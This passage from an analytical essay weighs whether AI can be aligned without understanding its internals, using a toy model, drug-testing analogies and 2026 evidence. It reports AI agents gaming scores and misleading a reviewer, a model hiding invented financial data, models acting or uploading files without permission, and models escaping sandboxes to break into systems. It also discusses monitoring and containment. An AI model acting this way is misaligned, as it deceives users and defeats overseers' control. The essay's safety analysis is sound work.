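and people train and test it only on the inputs 1, 2 and 3, where the right answer is 3x. The part multiplied by c is zero at all three inputs, so with w at 3 the model passes every test, whatever c is. At x = 10 the right answer is 30, but the model gives 30 + 504c, which is 80.4 if c is 0.1. Plain gradient descent never corrects this, because the slope of the loss for c is zero at every training input. Anyone who could read the formula would see the problem immediately.

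The full argument has more steps than the slogan, and some still need evidence.

| Step | How well established it is |
|---|---|
| Nobody chooses a network's parameters individually | True of any network trained by gradient descent |
| Different mechanisms can do equally well in training | Proved for small models and observed in larger ones |
| Developers can't choose which mechanism they get | Needs evidence on how far data, rewards and later training narrow the choice |
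| Mechanisms that agree on every test can differ elsewhere | Certainly possible, but needs evidence on how often and how badly |
| A very capable AI will pursue goals nobody intended | Needs evidence |
| People won't get a second chance after a serious failure | Needs evidence |

Passing tests doesn't guarantee good behaviour in new conditions, even if one rejects the last two steps in the table. The conclusion that advanced AI will probably be catastrophic requires every step.

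Soares had already argued in 2023 that people are badly placed to deal with this because they lack a science of artificial minds. He expects that understanding AI better will also make it more capable, probably before it makes it safer. Someone who works out how a model operates in order to direct it will see where it is inefficient, and others can use that knowledge to build a more capable model. He also doubts that officials could tell sound safety plans from poor ones without an accepted theory to judge them by. He suggests that researchers could show they understand AI by hand-writing small programs that do things only trained networks can do now, or by predicting strange failures before anyone sees them.

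He doesn't think a laboratory test can settle how an AI would behave with real power, because the AI may behave differently once people can no longer stop it.

Soares also claimed that AI "used to be a science", which many readers disputed. Earlier researchers had theories of thought but no machines capable of testing them, so calling their work more scientific than experiments on working machines is odd. His defenders replied that he meant only that people understand language models far less well than other things they engineer. The safety argument requires only that people lack that understanding now, whether or not AI used to be a science.

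### Can training do the job without a theory?

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the risk of doom at about 5% in 2023, thinks existing training methods can shape behaviour well enough. He rejects Yudkowsky's favourite warning, that evolution selected people for reproduction but produced people who like ice cream. Pope argues that people like ice cream and seek more of it because eating it is rewarding, so developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions.

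He also objects that the comparison confuses two situations. People today learn in the modern world, rather than finishing their learning on the savannah and then meeting new inputs. A single trained model should change less between training and use than two learners raised in different environments differ from each other.

Pope expects training to produce a much narrower range of mechanisms than is possible, because developers use similar architectures and train on similar human text. He adds that training has no adversary. A computer security measure that stops 99% of attacks may soon stop almost none, because attackers adapt, but gradient descent doesn't look for ways to defeat a training method that works.

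The small model can also illustrate his side. With weight decay, c shrinks at every step and nothing pushes it back, so the model ends up close to y = 3x everywhere. People would get safe behaviour at x = 10 without looking at c.

We need experiments to find out whether training has such a helpful bias towards honesty or obedience. Pope's advice about rewards is also hard to put into practice, as he partly acknowledges, because developers often use learned reward functions that they don't fully understand. If a grader checks only the finished work, it will reward a model that cheated successfully. In September 2026 OpenAI still called avoiding such rewards its first line of defence.

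### Testing without a mechanism

Medicine offers a precedent for relying on tests. Doctors gave people aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain, and researchers still debate how paracetamol works. Regulators can approve a drug if trials show that it is safe and effective, even if nobody knows how it works.

Trials can support precise claims about how often a system fails. If it passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, the rate is probably below one in a thousand, but a chatbot that answers a million requests a day could still fail nearly a thousand times. The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of what users will ask.

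Companies sold thalidomide as a sedative from 1957 without properly testing its effects in pregnancy, and it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. Testing an AI system involves a difficulty that testing a drug doesn't, because the system may detect the test and behave differently.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on a task for a long time. When OpenAI let some staff use it, the model failed in new ways that the existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the training and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

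Medicine works in much the same way, since doctors keep reporting side effects after a drug goes on sale. The method can make a system steadily safer without a theory, as long as the early failures are small enough to learn from. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that AI failures will stay that small, and a record of small failures can't prove them wrong.

### Ten failures that experiments reduced

The best recent evidence that AI can be controlled by experiment comes from automated research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

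For each failure, five Claude agents read earlier research, proposed ways to retrain a small open model, and shared their results. Each attempt could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the agents kept trying for up to 48 hours. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

A separate program tested each retrained model on three to five benchmarks and measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the model had closed. It combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root, so the agents gained little by ignoring one benchmark. If a method closed 50%, 50% and 2% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average would be 34% but the geometric mean only 17%.

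For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved the model on a benchmark never disclosed to the agents. The chosen methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and reduced the bad behaviour in almost all of the longer simulated conversations.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had one attempt each, while the winning automated score was the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores.

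The methods made models lie less without anyone needing to discover how a model represents a lie. Pope's view predicts this result, which counts against the idea that people can't direct a system until they understand it. But the methods didn't eliminate the failures, and the improvement didn't generalise when the agents optimised for a single benchmark. Success depended on someone having already identified the failure and built several good tests for it. The evidence is weakest for unknown failures, which are the ones Yudkowsky and Soares worry about.

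Most of the models were small. In one experiment closer to commercial practice, a different model, Claude Sonnet 5, chose training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version's alignment score was 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Chen and colleagues warn that this result covers only the ten failures they measured.

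The agents also sometimes cheated. Of 1,601 proposed methods, Chen and colleagues flagged 39, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. The monitor they used was also a Claude model, and it may have missed other cases.

### A model that OpenAI didn't release

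In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, from the blog thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken and more likely to go ahead with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

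Testing let OpenAI find these faults before the public could use the model. But training had not prevented them, and had even produced a model that behaved worse than the one before it. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further and try again. This is reasonable, but it shows how little the developers could predict, since they had to build the model to learn that it was less honest. We also can't infer how many faults they missed from the ones they found.

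Other cases from the same month involved concealment. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, one model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. Another uploaded a file to the internet without permission so it could cite it in its answer. OpenAI said the reports didn't show how common such behaviour was, so they can't support an estimate of the overall risk. But they do make Pope's point about enemies less reassuring. Gradient descent doesn't adapt to defeat the developers, but a model that hides its mistakes makes it harder for them to know what to correct.

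### What a safety case would have to show

After these incidents, OpenAI turned to safety cases, an idea from older industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer has to argue that the system is safe, and it isn't enough that nobody has found a problem.

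Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument a developer might use to show that an AI system is safe. The developer might argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls are strong enough to stop it, or that it is trustworthy even though it could do great harm. For much more powerful systems, people might rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved credible.

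The gap between engineering and science affects these arguments differently. Tests can give good evidence that a weak model lacks a dangerous ability, and engineers can build controls around a model without knowing how it works. But to argue that a powerful model is trustworthy in untested situations, they need some explanation of why it behaves well in tests.

OpenAI published guidelines on 29 September 2026 for reinforcement learning on frontier models. Under the guidelines, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, developers should submit a safety case before starting such a training run. Several senior managers should review it, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge should also be held accountable in their performance reviews for the safety case and any incident.

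The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what OpenAI thinks developers should have in place:

- **Alignment training:** Developers should remove faulty tasks from the training data and penalise models that exploit loopholes. They should also measure how often models recognise tests, and set a level at which this blocks the run.
- **Containment:** They should attack their own sandboxes (isolated computing environments) with partly trained versions of the model to find weaknesses.
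- **Monitoring:** They should watch for misbehaviour as it happens, keep records that nobody can alter, and be able to pause a run automatically.

OpenAI also recommends that automated graders not see a model's chain of thought. If they did, training could reward reasoning that looked innocent, and the chain of thought would become a worse guide to what the model was doing.

The guidelines don't cover deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. By 18 November the company had introduced safety cases, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also said that frontier training should run without live internet access, because "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm".

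Most of these measures are meant to work even if people don't understand the model, and they don't improve that understanding. That is sensible, but containment is harder to trust when the model is good at finding security flaws. In July, models in an OpenAI cybersecurity test got past restrictions on internet access and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. It now monitors its frontier models in most settings, but the monitors work better when a model writes down what it intends to do.

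### Guiding training from the inside

Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, wants to use them during training. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* compares current practice to guess-and-check, in which developers train a model, test it, change the data or rewards, and train it again. Goodfire proposes to look at what each example would teach the model and then choose which parts the model should learn.

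The essay illustrates this with a text that solves arithmetic problems in pirate language. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic but also starts talking like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire multiplies each feature's activity by how well its pattern matches the gradient, then averages over the text. Suppose the gradient for one token is (3, 4). If the arithmetic feature has the pattern (1, 0) and an activity of 2, its score is 2 × 3 = 6. If the pirate feature has the pattern (0, 1) and an activity of 1, its score is 1 × 4 = 4, so this text would affect both features.

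Deleting the pirate part of each gradient fails because the model learns another way to represent it. Goodfire claims that other algorithms avoid this. In one, a probe on a frozen copy of the model detects false statements, and its output serves as the reward for the copy being trained. Goodfire reports that this reduced falsehoods, and that the probe still worked on the trained model after up to billions of tokens of training.

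If this worked in general, developers could choose between mechanisms that score equally well, which would answer a central part of the "grown, not designed" argument. So far, these are Goodfire's claims about its own product. The company says its techniques can shape only fairly simple behaviours, and that features may change their meaning during training. The methods are also subject to the unexplained error in sparse autoencoders.

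Using the same tool to train a model and to check it creates a further problem. Training may change what the tool measures without changing the behaviour, and the tool's results would then wrongly indicate success. Goodfire suggests training with one set of interpretability methods and testing with another, which would help only if the second set can detect problems that the first misses.

Goodfire expects its approach to make models safer and to let them learn from fewer examples. This lends some support to Soares's prediction about capability, since a better understanding of training could also help people build stronger systems faster.

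### Is the gap widening?

Developers have many ways to measure what AI can do. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, on which Claude Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158. When older tests become too easy, researchers need harder ones, such as the third version of ARC. No comparable index measures how well people understand these systems.

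Without a measure of the gap, it is unclear what "widening" means. Suppose a model has 100 abilities and researchers can explain 10 of them. If its successor has 200 abilities and they can explain 30, the number they can't explain has risen from 90 to 170, but the share they can explain has also risen, from 10% to 15%. The gap has widened by the first measure and narrowed by the second. Real abilities are harder to count, and some explanations are much better than others.

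Understanding has clearly grown in absolute terms. Researchers can now trace steps in a commercial model that they could once trace only in a toy network. But they usually report selected cases, using different methods on different models, so the results don't form a trend. Capability has plausibly outpaced understanding, since many systems with new capabilities appear before anyone has explained their predecessors, but nobody has measured by how much.

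OpenAI has found that its models become harder to monitor as they become more capable, which is some evidence for a narrower form of the gap. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI propose limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. They argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it could do far more than people could understand. To pass the first limit, a developer would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model.

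OpenAI would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss of 1.94 that Hoffmann's formula predicts for Chinchilla gives a perplexity of about 7. This means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's own figures. A more basic problem is that perplexity measures only the model, so people would still need a way to measure how much of its behaviour they could follow.

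### Will automated research help people catch up?

AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The company produced these figures itself, using its own models to make the ratings. The figures don't measure whether people understand the resulting systems any better.

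OpenAI warns that AI which improved itself without enough safeguards could advance faster than people could understand or supervise, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. The company says fully autonomous self-improvement isn't happening today.

Automated researchers could speed up explanation too. They can label features, run thousands of interventions and look for cases where an explanation fails, all of which take people a long time. They could also help with the theory of training, where a computer can check formal proofs. But we may learn little about real networks from a correct proof about an unrealistic one.

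Automated research works best where success is easy to score. Researchers can count how many tests a new model passes, but they still disagree about what makes a good explanation. Chen and colleagues fear that a similar imbalance will make alignment improve more slowly than capability. In 48 hours, an agent can complete dozens of half-hour training runs, but only one experiment if the failure it is studying takes two days to appear.

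Their experiment required the agents to describe each method in a short paper before seeing its results, so that people could understand what the agents had tried and why. These papers make the research easier to check, but they explain the training method rather than the resulting network. The agents' methods also became more complex during each run. The agents were scored only on how well the retrained models behaved. Developers could reward explanation more directly, for instance by scoring agents on how accurately they predict a retrained model's behavior on unfamiliar inputs.
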